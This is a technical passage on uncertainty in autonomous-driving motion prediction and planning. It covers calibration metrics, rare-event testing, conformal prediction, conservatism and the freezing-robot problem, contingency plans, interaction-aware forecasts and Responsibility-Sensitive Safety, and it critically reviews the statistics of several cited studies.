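Researchers still use ensembles to detect unfamiliar scenes. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists several studies that do this using disagreement between networks, and describes the detection of unfamiliar scenes as relatively underexplored.

The benchmarks have also changed. *DriveMind* uses NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 routes of about 150 metres in towns 1 to 15, under varied weather and traffic. Bench2Drive gives separate scores for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. With so many more routes, success at one extra roundabout now has little effect on a method's score. But none of these scores separates roads that resemble the training data from roads that don't, a difference Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL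 to test.

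## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

A 1% limit on collision probability protects people only if events with a predicted probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. A model whose probabilities match observed frequencies is calibrated. Planners that use expected cost, CVaR or a chance constraint depend on calibration even in familiar traffic, whereas RIP never computes a collision probability.

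### Measuring calibration

Suppose 1,000 cars approach the junction with the side street and 700 of them turn off. Model A gives every car a 70% probability of turning off. Model B also receives the turn indicators as input. It gives 750 cars a 90% probability, and 675 of them turn off. It gives the other 250 a 10% probability, and 25 turn off. Model C divides the cars in the same way but gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%.

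Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is far more useful to a planner because it is sharper. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. Model C is sharper still, but it is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and averages the gaps between forecast and outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|f_b − p_b|

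Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b, p_b is their average probability, and f_b is how often the event happened. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also serves as a training loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened.

| Model | Stated probabilities | Observed frequencies | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.61 |
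| B | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 99% and 1% | 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |

ECE doesn't distinguish A from B. NLL does, but it rewards sharpness as well as calibration, so it also ranks C above A, even though C is miscalibrated and A isn't. Better NLL therefore doesn't prove better calibration.

To check the calibration of predicted positions, researchers usually draw regions that should contain 10%, 20% and so on of the true positions, then measure the percentage that falls inside the regions at each level, called the coverage. Shah and colleagues plot actual against intended coverage and define expected calibration error (ECE) as the average perpendicular distance between this curve and the diagonal. If the 50% regions contain 70% of the positions, the gap in coverage is 0.20 but the perpendicular distance is 0.14, so multiplying their ECE by about 1.4 gives the average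 gap in coverage. Chugh and Dorn recommend reporting negative log-likelihood (NLL), coverage and calibration error alongside displacement error.

### Rare events

A model can score well on all these measures even when its most important probabilities are badly wrong. If it puts the chance of a collision at 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the gap is only 0.0009, which hardly affects the ECE, but the ego vehicle would crash ten times as often as predicted. Coverage also doesn't measure where the misses fall. A 95% region that contains 95% of positions has perfect coverage whether the other 5% lie a few centimetres outside it or in the ego vehicle's lane.

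Checking a small probability directly takes a lot of data. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need enough trials that this chance is at most 5% when p is 0.0001. That takes about 30,000 trials with no events, or about 47,000 with one event.

A car that made ten left turns a day would need about eight years to complete 30,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need three days. A software update that changes the forecasts could make the old trials irrelevant. The trials must also be independent. If a model updates its forecast ten times a second while a car approaches for three seconds, it produces 30 forecasts of a single outcome, which do not count as 30 independent trials.

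Even 30,000 event-free trials support only a claim about the average risk. Suppose 1% of them are at night in heavy rain, where the risk is 1 in 200, and the others carry no risk. The overall risk is then 1 in 20,000, well within the limit, and all 300 rainy trials have a 22% chance of passing without an event. A planner that relied on the average would underestimate the risk on a rainy night by a factor of 100.

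### Three predictors in one planner

Shah and colleagues tested how much the quality of a forecast's probabilities affects driving by running their planner, which uses keep-out ellipses, with three different predictors. The tests used closed-loop nuPlan scenarios with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. Trajectron++ is a neural network that outputs a Gaussian mixture for each road user. HAICU has the same design but can also take in the perception software's uncertainty about what an object is, such as an 80% chance of a cyclist and a 20% chance of a pedestrian. The third predictor is a baseline that assumes every road user keeps its current velocity. It puts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 14 cm around each predicted position, even eight seconds ahead.

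The table gives results for eight-second forecasts, with standard errors for the driving measures. The displacement error is for the closest of five sampled trajectories, and progress is relative to the human driver's.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| NLL | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
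| Progress | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision | 1.19 ± 0.40 s | 2.52 ± 0.65 s | 1.69 ± 0.75 s |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ in the overall score is 3.3 times the standard error of the difference (treating the two sets of runs as independent), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the constant-velocity baseline is only 1.2 times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With three-second forecasts, the scores were 0.64 for Trajectron++, 0.72 for HAICU and 0.70 for the baseline, which are too close to rank.

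Shah and colleagues conclude that NLL and entropy predict planning performance better than displacement error does. They credit HAICU's success to better calibration, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. HAICU and Trajectron++ have the same ECE at eight seconds, and at three seconds HAICU's is slightly worse, 0.19 against 0.17. HAICU's advantage is in NLL and entropy, and lower entropy only means a narrower distribution. The difference in entropy at eight seconds implies that Trajectron++'s Gaussians typically cover about 6.5 times as much area as HAICU's.

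The baseline also complicates the conclusion about NLL. Its NLL of 1,720 is by far the worst, yet it led to better driving than Trajectron++. Its NLL is so high because it uses a fixed, narrow Gaussian, under which a single 12-metre error adds 3,600 to the loss. ECE counts each miss once, regardless of size. At three seconds, the baseline had the best ECE of the three, 0.08, with an NLL of 40.

The closed-loop test couldn't show the benefit of passing on uncertainty about object types either, because nuPlan, unlike the dataset used to train HAICU, doesn't supply those probabilities. In one example scene, HAICU assigned increasing probability to the car behind turning right, while Trajectron++ didn't predict the turn at all. If such cases explain the result, the benefit came from predicting the right behaviours rather than from estimating their uncertainty accurately.

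In a second test, Shah and colleagues multiplied all the covariances by factors from 1/4 to 5 before passing them to the planner. Shrinking HAICU's covariances to a third raised the driving score from 0.73 to 0.77, while enlarging them fivefold lowered it to 0.64. The time to collision was 3.19 seconds without scaling and between 1.83 and 2.37 seconds with enlarged covariances. But the standard errors of these times are 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, so the test doesn't show that enlarging the covariances made driving more dangerous.

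The gain from shrinking the covariances, from 0.73 to 0.77, is also within the noise, since the score without scaling was 0.73 here but 0.79 in the main comparison. Shah and colleagues take the gain as a sign that HAICU's forecasts are too wide. It could also come from the planner's keep-out regions, which are stricter than the collision limit requires. With a 95% region, engineers could shrink perfectly calibrated covariances to about 45% of their size and still hold the collision probability at each step to 5%.

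Trajectron++'s driving score generally fell as its covariances were scaled up. It was 0.58 for all three reduced sizes, 0.56 without scaling, and 0.52, 0.51, 0.43 and 0.47 as the covariances grew. Shah and colleagues, however, describe the model's response to scaling as erratic, with no clear trend in any measure. The width of the covariances alone doesn't explain why Trajectron++ did worse than HAICU, because reducing them to a quarter of their original size brought them much closer to HAICU's but barely improved the score.

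### Training and rescaling for calibration

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) measured calibration more directly in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. They argue that training with NLL tends to produce miscalibrated Gaussians because one part of the loss favours small covariances and another favours large ones. But in one dimension, for an error e, these parts are log σ and e²/(2σ²), and the average of their sum is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. With enough data, the two parts together therefore produce the right width. Overfitting is a more likely cause of the miscalibration. A network that has partly memorised its training recordings makes smaller errors on them than on new ones, so it learns widths that are too narrow.

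Their alternative loss targets calibration directly. For each forecast, the software measures the distance from the predicted to the true position in units of the predicted spread. If the predicted Gaussians are right, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so 39% of positions lie within one standard deviation and 86% within two. The loss penalises deviations from this distribution, as well as errors in the predicted position.

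The researchers trained four network designs on four sets of pedestrian recordings, using both losses, and put a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians. The new loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 pairs of network and dataset. The robot's success rate rose in ten pairs, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On one dataset, switching a network to the new loss nearly tripled its displacement error, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, but raised the robot's success rate from 80% to 91%, or five more successes in 44 runs. The robot also took about twice as long to reach its goal. The results moderately support the view that calibration helps a planner, and more strongly support the view that displacement error is a poor guide to how well the robot will do.

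The improvement in calibration partly carried over to new places. When the researchers trained the newest network on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, the average gap in coverage was 15 percentage points with the new loss and 20 with NLL. When training and test data came from the same place, the gaps were 6 and 11 points.

Recalibration corrects a network's predictions after training, using recordings left out of training. If events with a stated probability of 1% happen 3% of the time, the software can replace 1% with 3%. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, it can multiply the covariance by half the average squared distance between the predicted mean and the actual position, measured in units of the predicted spread. That average should be 2, so an average of 4 would double the covariance.

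Xue and colleagues choose one such factor for each future time step by minimising NLL on held-out trajectories. Applying the factors takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. In their simulated corridor, recalibration raised the robot's success rate from 94% to 96% with six pedestrians, from 86% to 93% with nine and from 88% to 92% with twelve. With three pedestrians, the robot always succeeded with or without recalibration. All three changes were gains, but if each rate comes from 100 runs, as the whole percentages suggest, even the largest is about 1.6 times its standard error.

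If the forecasts are too narrow for cyclists and too wide for cars, a single factor per time step will be a compromise that suits neither. It also can't add a mode that the network missed, such as the right turn that Trajectron++ didn't predict.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out recordings, but it comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network or on the shape of its errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner around it. For a position at one future moment, the method works as follows:

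1. Engineers set aside n recordings for calibration and train the network on the rest.
2. The network forecasts the position in each calibration recording, and the software measures how far the forecast is from the recorded position.
3. The software sorts these n errors from smallest to largest.
4. To allow a miss with probability δ, it multiplies (n + 1) by (1 − δ), rounds up, and takes the error with that rank as the radius C.
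5. On the road, the software draws a circle of radius C around each new forecast. The planner keeps the ego vehicle outside the circle, with an extra safety distance.

With 99 past errors and a δ of 5%, the rank is 95, so the 95th smallest error gives a 95% region. If the new scene is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, past and new. It therefore has a 95% chance of being one of the lowest 95, and so within C. With fewer than 19 past errors, the rank would be higher than the number of errors, and the radius would have to be infinite.

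The method produces a valid region even for a bad network, but that region is large. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that the method doesn't improve the network's forecasts and uses up recordings that could have gone into training.

Planning a manoeuvre requires prediction regions for many time steps. To cover 20 steps with a total miss probability of 5%, Lindemann and colleagues' method allows a miss probability of 0.25% at each step. The rank formula then requires at least 399 calibration trajectories, and with exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded for that step. Dividing the miss probability this way usually makes the regions larger than necessary, because prediction errors tend to persist from one step to the next. In a simulation with 2,000 calibration trajectories, the regions fully contained 498 of 500 new trajectories, or 99.6% against a target of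 95%.

An alternative is to score each trajectory by its largest prediction error at any step. Nineteen calibration trajectories are then enough for a 95% region. However, the region is a circle with the same radius at every step, so it is usually far too big for the near future.

The planner does better when it replans at every step than when it follows its original plan. The guarantee then depends only on the small circles one step ahead, and replanning reduced the average cost from 414 to 367 in the same simulation. The guarantee also assumes that some plan satisfies the constraints at every step, which may not be true in a crowd.

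Lindemann and colleagues also ran a car through a junction with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator, with a 5% limit on the chance of breaking the safety distance. The car broke it in one of 100 runs. This is within the limit, but it supports only a claim that the true rate is below about 4.7%. The theory also does not fully cover the test. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the researchers divided the 5% over 30 steps because they had limited calibration data. They also used the smallest of several radii for each forecast length and let the planner exceed the constraint when it had no other solution.

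The same method can produce a region with a miss probability of only 1 in 10,000, but it then needs at least 9,999 calibration errors for a single time step, or 199,999 trajectories for 20 steps. The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a 95% region varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a particular company's region may well cover only 92%. To be 95% confident that a region sized by the largest recorded error has a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers again need about 30,000 independent trials.

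### Coverage in different kinds of scene

The conformal guarantee is also an average over scenes. If nine in ten scenes are on open road with 99% coverage and the rest are at junctions with 59% coverage, overall coverage is still 95%.

Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for each kind of scene. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calibrates this way on recorded nuPlan traffic. It also uses a statistical model of how errors at different time steps are related, which avoids splitting the budget evenly. The areas in the table are averages over time steps and modes.

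| Scene | Coverage, 80% target | Area | Coverage, 95% target | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 91% | 29 m² | 99% | 529 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 85% | 41 m² | 97% | 390 m² |
| Lane changes | 83% | 69 m² | 94% | 657 m² |
| Junctions | 83% | 303 m² | 96% | 1,313 m² |

(Shu and colleagues label the second row "roundabout", but the nuPlan scenes they list for it are all pick-up and drop-off areas.)

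Coverage was close to or above the target in every category, but at junctions the 95% region is as large as a circle with a radius of about 20 metres. These figures also make the predictor look better than it is, because a forecast counts as correct if the region around any one of its modes contains the whole path. That mode can't be identified in advance, so the planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them.

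Calibrating each category separately leaves fewer recordings for each one, and the guarantee is still an average within the category. The figure for all junctions could be 96% while the figure for junctions where a van blocks the view is much lower.

### When the data change

The argument about the 100 places works only if the new scene and the calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent scenes from the same distribution are exchangeable, but scenes from a new city or the first snow of winter may not be exchangeable with the calibration scenes.

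*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the prediction region to allow for a limited change in the data. In the simplest version, if new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points, a region that covered 97% of the old data will cover at least 95% of the new. The paper's method kept valid coverage under several kinds of shift in ORCA, a simulator of people avoiding one another. But someone has to decide how large a shift to allow for, and a company that has not yet driven in a city lacks the data to measure it.

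The ego vehicle's own driving can cause a shift. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the vehicle's movements don't change what pedestrians do, and suggest that this is approximately true when a car drives cautiously. If engineers calibrate the regions on recordings of a cautious car and the regions turn out to be small, the planner drives closer to pedestrians, who then react in ways that the recordings don't contain. Recalibrating on new recordings would change the regions, which would change the driving again.

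*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem with one car and one pedestrian. The predictor assumed the pedestrian would keep the same speed and direction, but the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car. The target coverage was 90%. For regions calibrated only once, with a radius of about 0.54 metres, coverage fell to almost zero. Recalibrating after every change of driving policy also gave almost no coverage at first, and coverage recovered only once the policy settled.

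The pedestrian left the predicted region by moving away from the car, which is usually the safe direction, so these failures weren't necessarily collisions. A pedestrian who speeds up to cross in front of the car could also leave the region, with a worse result.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution is to add a margin before each change of policy:

new radius = q + β·(size of the change in the car's controls)

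Here q is the radius calculated from recordings under the current policy, and β is an upper bound on how far the pedestrian's position can shift for a given change in the controls. The researchers start with a very cautious policy, collect 1,000 runs, update the radius and repeat. The radius settled at about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

The method needs a value for β, which is hard to justify for real people. If the car slows a little, a pedestrian who was going to wait may decide to cross, ending up several metres from where they would have been. A valid β would therefore have to be very large. The method's advantage over ordinary conformal prediction also depends on how strongly others react. In a second simulation, with drones that had learned to avoid collisions, no method had a collision, although the new method ended with the smallest regions and the best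 progress.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between updating the regions and updating the controller, and gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

### Adaptive regions

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the regions while the vehicle is moving. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use a rule that changes the allowed miss probability δₜ after every observation:

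δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ·(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the last region missed and 0 if it didn't. The software then uses the new allowance in the usual rank formula, with recent errors from the current drive. Suppose the target and γ are both 0.05. A miss cuts the allowance from 5% to 0.25%, which makes the next region much larger. Each success adds 0.25 percentage points, so the allowance takes 19 successes to return to 5%. A second miss straight after the first would make the allowance negative and the region infinite.

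This rule doesn't need exchangeable data, and its guarantee holds even if road users change their behaviour in response to the ego vehicle. With the settings above, the coverage of forecasts one step ahead is guaranteed to average at least 94.8% over the first 1,000 steps. But the guarantee covers only this average over time, so the misses could still occur mostly when a pedestrian is close. A rule that drew an infinite region 95% of the time and no region otherwise would also meet the target, despite being useless.

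The software can't check a four-second forecast until four seconds later, when the ego vehicle may already have driven through the forecast region. Dixit and colleagues apply the same update to longer forecasts after this delay, but their guarantee doesn't cover those forecasts. They tested the method on a drone dodging a flying frisbee, where one fast-moving object produces a stream of new errors. When a driver pulls out once, the software has no earlier errors to learn from.

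*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed regions for planning a long route with adaptive ones for reacting to nearby obstacles. For each place and moment, the long-range planner finds the distance to the nearest predicted obstacle. Its confidence that the place is safe is the share of past prediction errors smaller than that distance. The planner can then accept lower confidence at one point of a route to shorten the journey, although the risks still add up along the route.

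Liang and colleagues also let the software adjust the confidence level so that a feasible route still exists. This lets the robot keep moving where a fixed 95% region would block every path. But the confidence level then depends partly on how crowded the surroundings are, and it is lowest where the robot has the least room for error.

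## Conservatism: when caution has its own costs

A planner could avoid most collisions by hardly ever moving, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that it drives well. Conservatism is caution beyond what the actual risk calls for, and it causes delay, discomfort and sometimes crashes. In the left-turn example, where a collision counts as 10,000 seconds of delay, waiting takes 8 seconds. If the oncoming car really has a 10% chance of accelerating, creeping forward averages 12.9 seconds, counting the collision risk, so waiting is justified. If the real chance is 1%, creeping averages 3.9 seconds, and a car that waits wastes about 4 seconds per turn.

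Nobody can tell from a single turn whether a car's caution was justified or excessive, because in both cases the car waits and nothing happens. The judgement also depends on how heavily a collision is weighted.

Waiting can also be dangerous. If a stationary car has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hit from behind on each turn, and a creeping car has no risk of that but about a 1 in 5,300 chance of some other collision, then the option that looks cautious is slightly less safe as well as slower.

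### How excess caution builds up

Engineers often protect against each kind of error separately, which can make the total margin larger than they intended. Suppose the errors in the ego vehicle's own position, the other car's measured position and the forecast are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 metres. A margin of 1.645 standard deviations covers 95% of each error in the dangerous direction, and the three margins add up to 3.1 metres. But because large errors rarely coincide, the combined error has a standard deviation of only 1.3 metres, and a margin of 2.1 metres would cover 95% of it. The extra metre cuts the chance of exceeding the margin from the intended 5% to 0.8%. Lindemann and colleagues' conformal regions were larger than necessary for a similar reason.

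A worst-case rule over an ensemble becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows, because adding a network can raise the highest estimated cost but never lower it. Suppose the true cost of creeping is 3.9 seconds, and each network's estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The planner waits if any estimate exceeds 8 seconds. With one network it waits 2% of the time, with five 10%, with twenty 33% and with fifty 64%. It waits most often with fifty, even though the average of their estimates would be very accurate. Real networks share many of their errors, so the increase would be slower.

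*Branch-Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Motion Planning under Multi-Modal Uncertainty* (Xing, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of conservatism. A planner with chance constraints usually looks for one trajectory that stays acceptably safe until the end of the forecast, whatever the other drivers intend. But the ego vehicle will see which course of action each driver takes, so the planner is guarding against futures that it will soon be able to rule out. Replanning corrects the later part of the trajectory, but by then the car has already made a first move that was chosen as if the planner would learn nothing more about the other drivers' intentions.

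A planner can also be too cautious because its forecasts ignore how people react to the ego vehicle. If the forecast keeps an approaching driver's speed fixed whatever the ego vehicle does, the planner cannot account for the possibility that the driver will let the vehicle in.

### The freezing robot argument

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. In a doctoral thesis, Trautman (2013) called this freezing robot problem a fundamental impediment to classical motion planning. The argument has four premises:

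1. The planner forecasts people's movements without regard to what the robot does.
2. In a dense enough crowd, these forecasts leave no path that meets the safety limit.
3. More accurate forecasts of the same kind don't solve this, because the exact paths that people would take in the robot's absence may leave no gap wide enough.
4. People get through such crowds by making room for one another, and they will do the same for a robot.

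The planner should therefore forecast the robot's and people's movements jointly, so that it can find paths that open only if someone steps aside.

Even a perfect forecast of other cars' movements can leave an autonomous vehicle unable to merge if it ignores how drivers react to the vehicle. Suppose the cars in the next lane leave gaps of 12 metres, and the ego vehicle needs 15 metres: 5 for its own length and 5 clear at each end. If the other drivers don't react, no gap will be large enough, however long the ego vehicle waits. But if one driver slows by 1 m/s for three seconds, the gap ahead of that driver grows to 15 metres.

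Trautman and Krause go further and write that predictive uncertainty has little to do with freezing. This is too strong for lighter traffic. If the gap is 20 metres and the forecast of its length has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the planner needs 15 metres plus a 95% margin of 3.3, or 18.3 metres in total, and the car merges. With a standard deviation of 4 metres, the planner needs 21.6 metres and the car stays put, so a better forecast would be enough to unfreeze it. Their argument shows only that better forecasts can't prevent freezing in the densest traffic.

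There is good evidence for the fourth premise at walking pace. Trautman and colleagues later ran a robot through dense crowds in a university cafeteria 488 times, and a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. Cooperation is less dependable on the road. A driver with right of way has no duty to make room, may be looking at a phone, and needs far more distance to react than a pedestrian. But a car at a junction can often wait for traffic to thin out, so freezing matters most where traffic stays dense for a long time or where the car has already stopped in a bad place.

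### Braking when the plans disagree

EnDfuser, the planner in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, illustrates the trade-off between safety and progress. It draws 128 possible trajectories for the car and normally follows one at random. An added rule stops the car if the variance of the speeds implied by these trajectories exceeds a threshold. The best threshold, 0.4, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 m/s. The rule would stop the car if half the trajectories stood still and the other half moved at 1.3 m/s, a walking pace.

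The rule was tested on two benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. LAV uses two towns left out of training, while Longest6 uses the training towns but has denser traffic. The driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and running red lights.

| Measure | LAV, no rule | LAV, with rule | Longest6, no rule | Longest6, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 76.4 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
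| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Route completed | 98.7% | 98.9% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| Timeouts | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

On LAV the rule raised the driving score by 1.7 points. On Longest6 it also reduced collisions, but the car ran out of time more often and the score fell slightly. Both score changes are small compared with the noise. Each figure averages 27 runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, so even the LAV gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error. A stricter threshold of 0.3 didn't make driving safer, and collisions on Longest6 rose back to 1.11 per kilometre.

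Braking more often also lowers the average speed, which could reduce collisions by itself. To check this, the researchers made the car drive slightly slower everywhere, without the rule. Slowing the car by 1 km/h raised the score on LAV by about as much as the rule did, but caused more timeouts. They conclude that the rule tends to make the car brake in the right places. That is plausible, though the difference in timeouts is indirect evidence.

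It's also unclear how often the rule applied. The paper reports that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames, or no more than seven frames in a full run of Longest6. Seven brief commands to brake could hardly change both collisions and timeouts, so either the percentage is a misprint or the differences are mostly chance.

Of the 100 moments of greatest disagreement in one Longest6 run, 83 involved other traffic. Seven of the 100 included a collision, and nine others included unsafe driving such as cutting across traffic. In the remaining 84, an emergency stop would probably have delayed the car for no benefit. A run of that length has about 59 vehicle collisions, so stopping at all 100 moments could have prevented at most about one in eight of them.

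Part of the difficulty is that the rule can only brake. If half the trajectories clear a junction and the other half stop before it, either option may be safe, but a car that brakes after entering the junction stops in the middle of it. The planner would do better to find a first move that is compatible with both options.

### Contingency plans

A contingency plan does this. It shares its first moments between all the possible futures and then branches according to what others do. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from a point where another car may cross its path or turn off. A single trajectory that is safe in both cases has to stop within 30 metres, so the car starts braking at once, at 1.7 m/s². A contingency plan could work like this:

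1. For one second the ego vehicle keeps its speed, which leaves 20 metres.
2. If the other car has started to cross, the ego vehicle brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops in time.
3. If the other car has started to turn off, the ego vehicle drives on.

The shared part can't last much longer. After two seconds, only 10 metres would remain and the car would have to brake hard, at 5 m/s². After two and a half seconds, it would have to brake at 10 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road.

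The benefit is small in this example because an ordinary planner would also detect the other car turning off, and the vehicle would lose only a little speed. The benefit is larger when an ordinary planner would never start a manoeuvre, such as an overtake that would be unsafe under one possible future.

In mathematical terms, the planner chooses a sequence of controls U for every branch at the same time and minimises

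π₁·J(U₁) + … + π_B·J(U_B)

Here π is the probability of a branch and J is its cost. All branches must use the same controls until the branching time. After that, each branch only has to be safe for the behaviours assigned to it.

The number of branches can grow very quickly. In Xing and colleagues' simulations, four nearby vehicles with two possible behaviours each gave 16 combinations, and computing one plan took more than 600 milliseconds. Their planner therefore estimates roughly what the ego vehicle would do in each combination and merges those that lead to nearly the same lane and speed. For example, a vehicle so far ahead that its lane change makes no difference needs no separate branch. Merging brought the planning time below 100 milliseconds. The planner then sets the branching time to when the remaining forecasts differ clearly relative to their uncertainty.

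Xing and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-lane motorway, where the ego vehicle tried to overtake two slower vehicles that might change lanes. They combined 12 starting states for the ego vehicle with 30 for the others. A failure in the table is a collision or a moment when the planner found no feasible plan. The cost penalises abrupt control and departures from the desired speed and lane.

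| Planner | Failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the most likely forecast | 14.9% | 291 |
| One trajectory for all forecasts | 0% | 728 |
| Branches, ignoring the spread around each forecast | 3.3% | 109 |
| Branches after a fixed 0.2 seconds | 3.1% | 294 |
| Full method | 0% | 119 |

The full method cut the cost by 84% compared with the single cautious trajectory, without adding failures. This is strong evidence that much of that planner's caution was unnecessary in these scenes. The fixed-time result also shows that branching too early is dangerous, because the plan relies on information the car doesn't yet have. With no failures in 360 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

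In one example, a simulated vehicle started changing lanes at 1.0 seconds, but the prediction software rated staying in lane as more likely until 1.6 seconds. In the example with the crossing car, the same 0.6-second delay would leave 14 metres instead of 20, and the ego vehicle would have to brake at 3.6 m/s² instead of 2.5. Real drivers would be harder to predict, because the simulated vehicles followed the same kind of motion model that the software assumed.

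The planner also gains some freedom by guarding less against unlikely behaviour. The required confidence of avoiding a collision in each mode rises with the mode's probability μ, for example as μ^φ with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a mode with a probability of 4% needs a confidence of only 20%. Shah and colleagues' planner was too cautious because it applied the full limit even to very unlikely modes. This formula requires so much less confidence for such modes that an engineer would have to check how much total risk it allows.

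### Predicting how others will react

The forecasts in a contingency plan may still ignore the ego vehicle's influence on other road users. Interaction-aware prediction includes this influence by conditioning the forecast on a candidate trajectory T for the ego vehicle, so the ordinary prediction Y ~ P(S, I) becomes Y ~ P(S, I, T). The planner makes a separate forecast for each candidate and compares the resulting costs.

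Suppose the ego vehicle can edge into the next lane now, with a delay of 2 seconds, or wait 15 seconds for a bigger gap. If it edges in now and the driver behind the gap makes room, there is no risk. If the driver doesn't make room, there is a 0.5% chance of a collision. With the usual penalty of 10,000 seconds per collision, that risk is equivalent to an average delay of 50 seconds.

1. The ordinary forecast gives a 10% chance that the driver makes room, because drivers seldom open a gap for no reason. Merging costs 2 + 0.9 × 50, or 47 seconds, so the ego vehicle waits.
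2. The interaction-aware forecast assumes that the ego vehicle signals and edges over. It gives a 90% chance that the driver makes room. Merging now costs 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 7 seconds, so the ego vehicle goes.

Merging is the better choice only if the chance of the driver making room is above 74%, so it matters how the 90% was estimated. Suppose it came from recordings of 100 encounters. In 50 of them the other driver was willing to make room, and the merging driver could tell from a slight slowing or a wave. Drivers merged in 45 of these 50 encounters and in only 5 of the others, so room was available in 90% of the recorded merges. But an ego vehicle that merges without reading these signs will find a willing driver only half the time, and merging then loses an average of 27 seconds. The planner should therefore use the probability that the other driver would make room if it made the car merge,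 which the 90% overstates because people chose when to merge.

This mistake makes a planner too aggressive, and it can be hard to spot because other drivers will usually brake to avoid a crash. The car may have few collisions while forcing many people to brake. A contingency plan reduces the danger. The ego vehicle can signal and edge over slightly, then merge only if the driver behind has slowed down. The plan then doesn't depend on the 90% prediction being right, as long as the car can still return to its lane.

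There is less evidence for interaction-aware planning than for branching. Xing and colleagues' prediction software accounts for interactions between vehicles, but they leave explicit modelling of the ego vehicle's influence within the branches to future work. A later version of Trautman's method ran in near real time on a laptop and was competitive with people for safety and efficiency on a dataset of recorded crowds, but recordings can't show whether those people would have made room for a robot.

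### Fixed bounds instead of probabilities

Some engineers would keep probabilities out of safety decisions altogether. They set limits on what other road users can reasonably do and require the car to be safe against anything within those limits. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap of

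d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The formula assumes that the front car, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The rear car, travelling at v_r, accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 38 metres. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and there are no collisions if everyone follows the rules.

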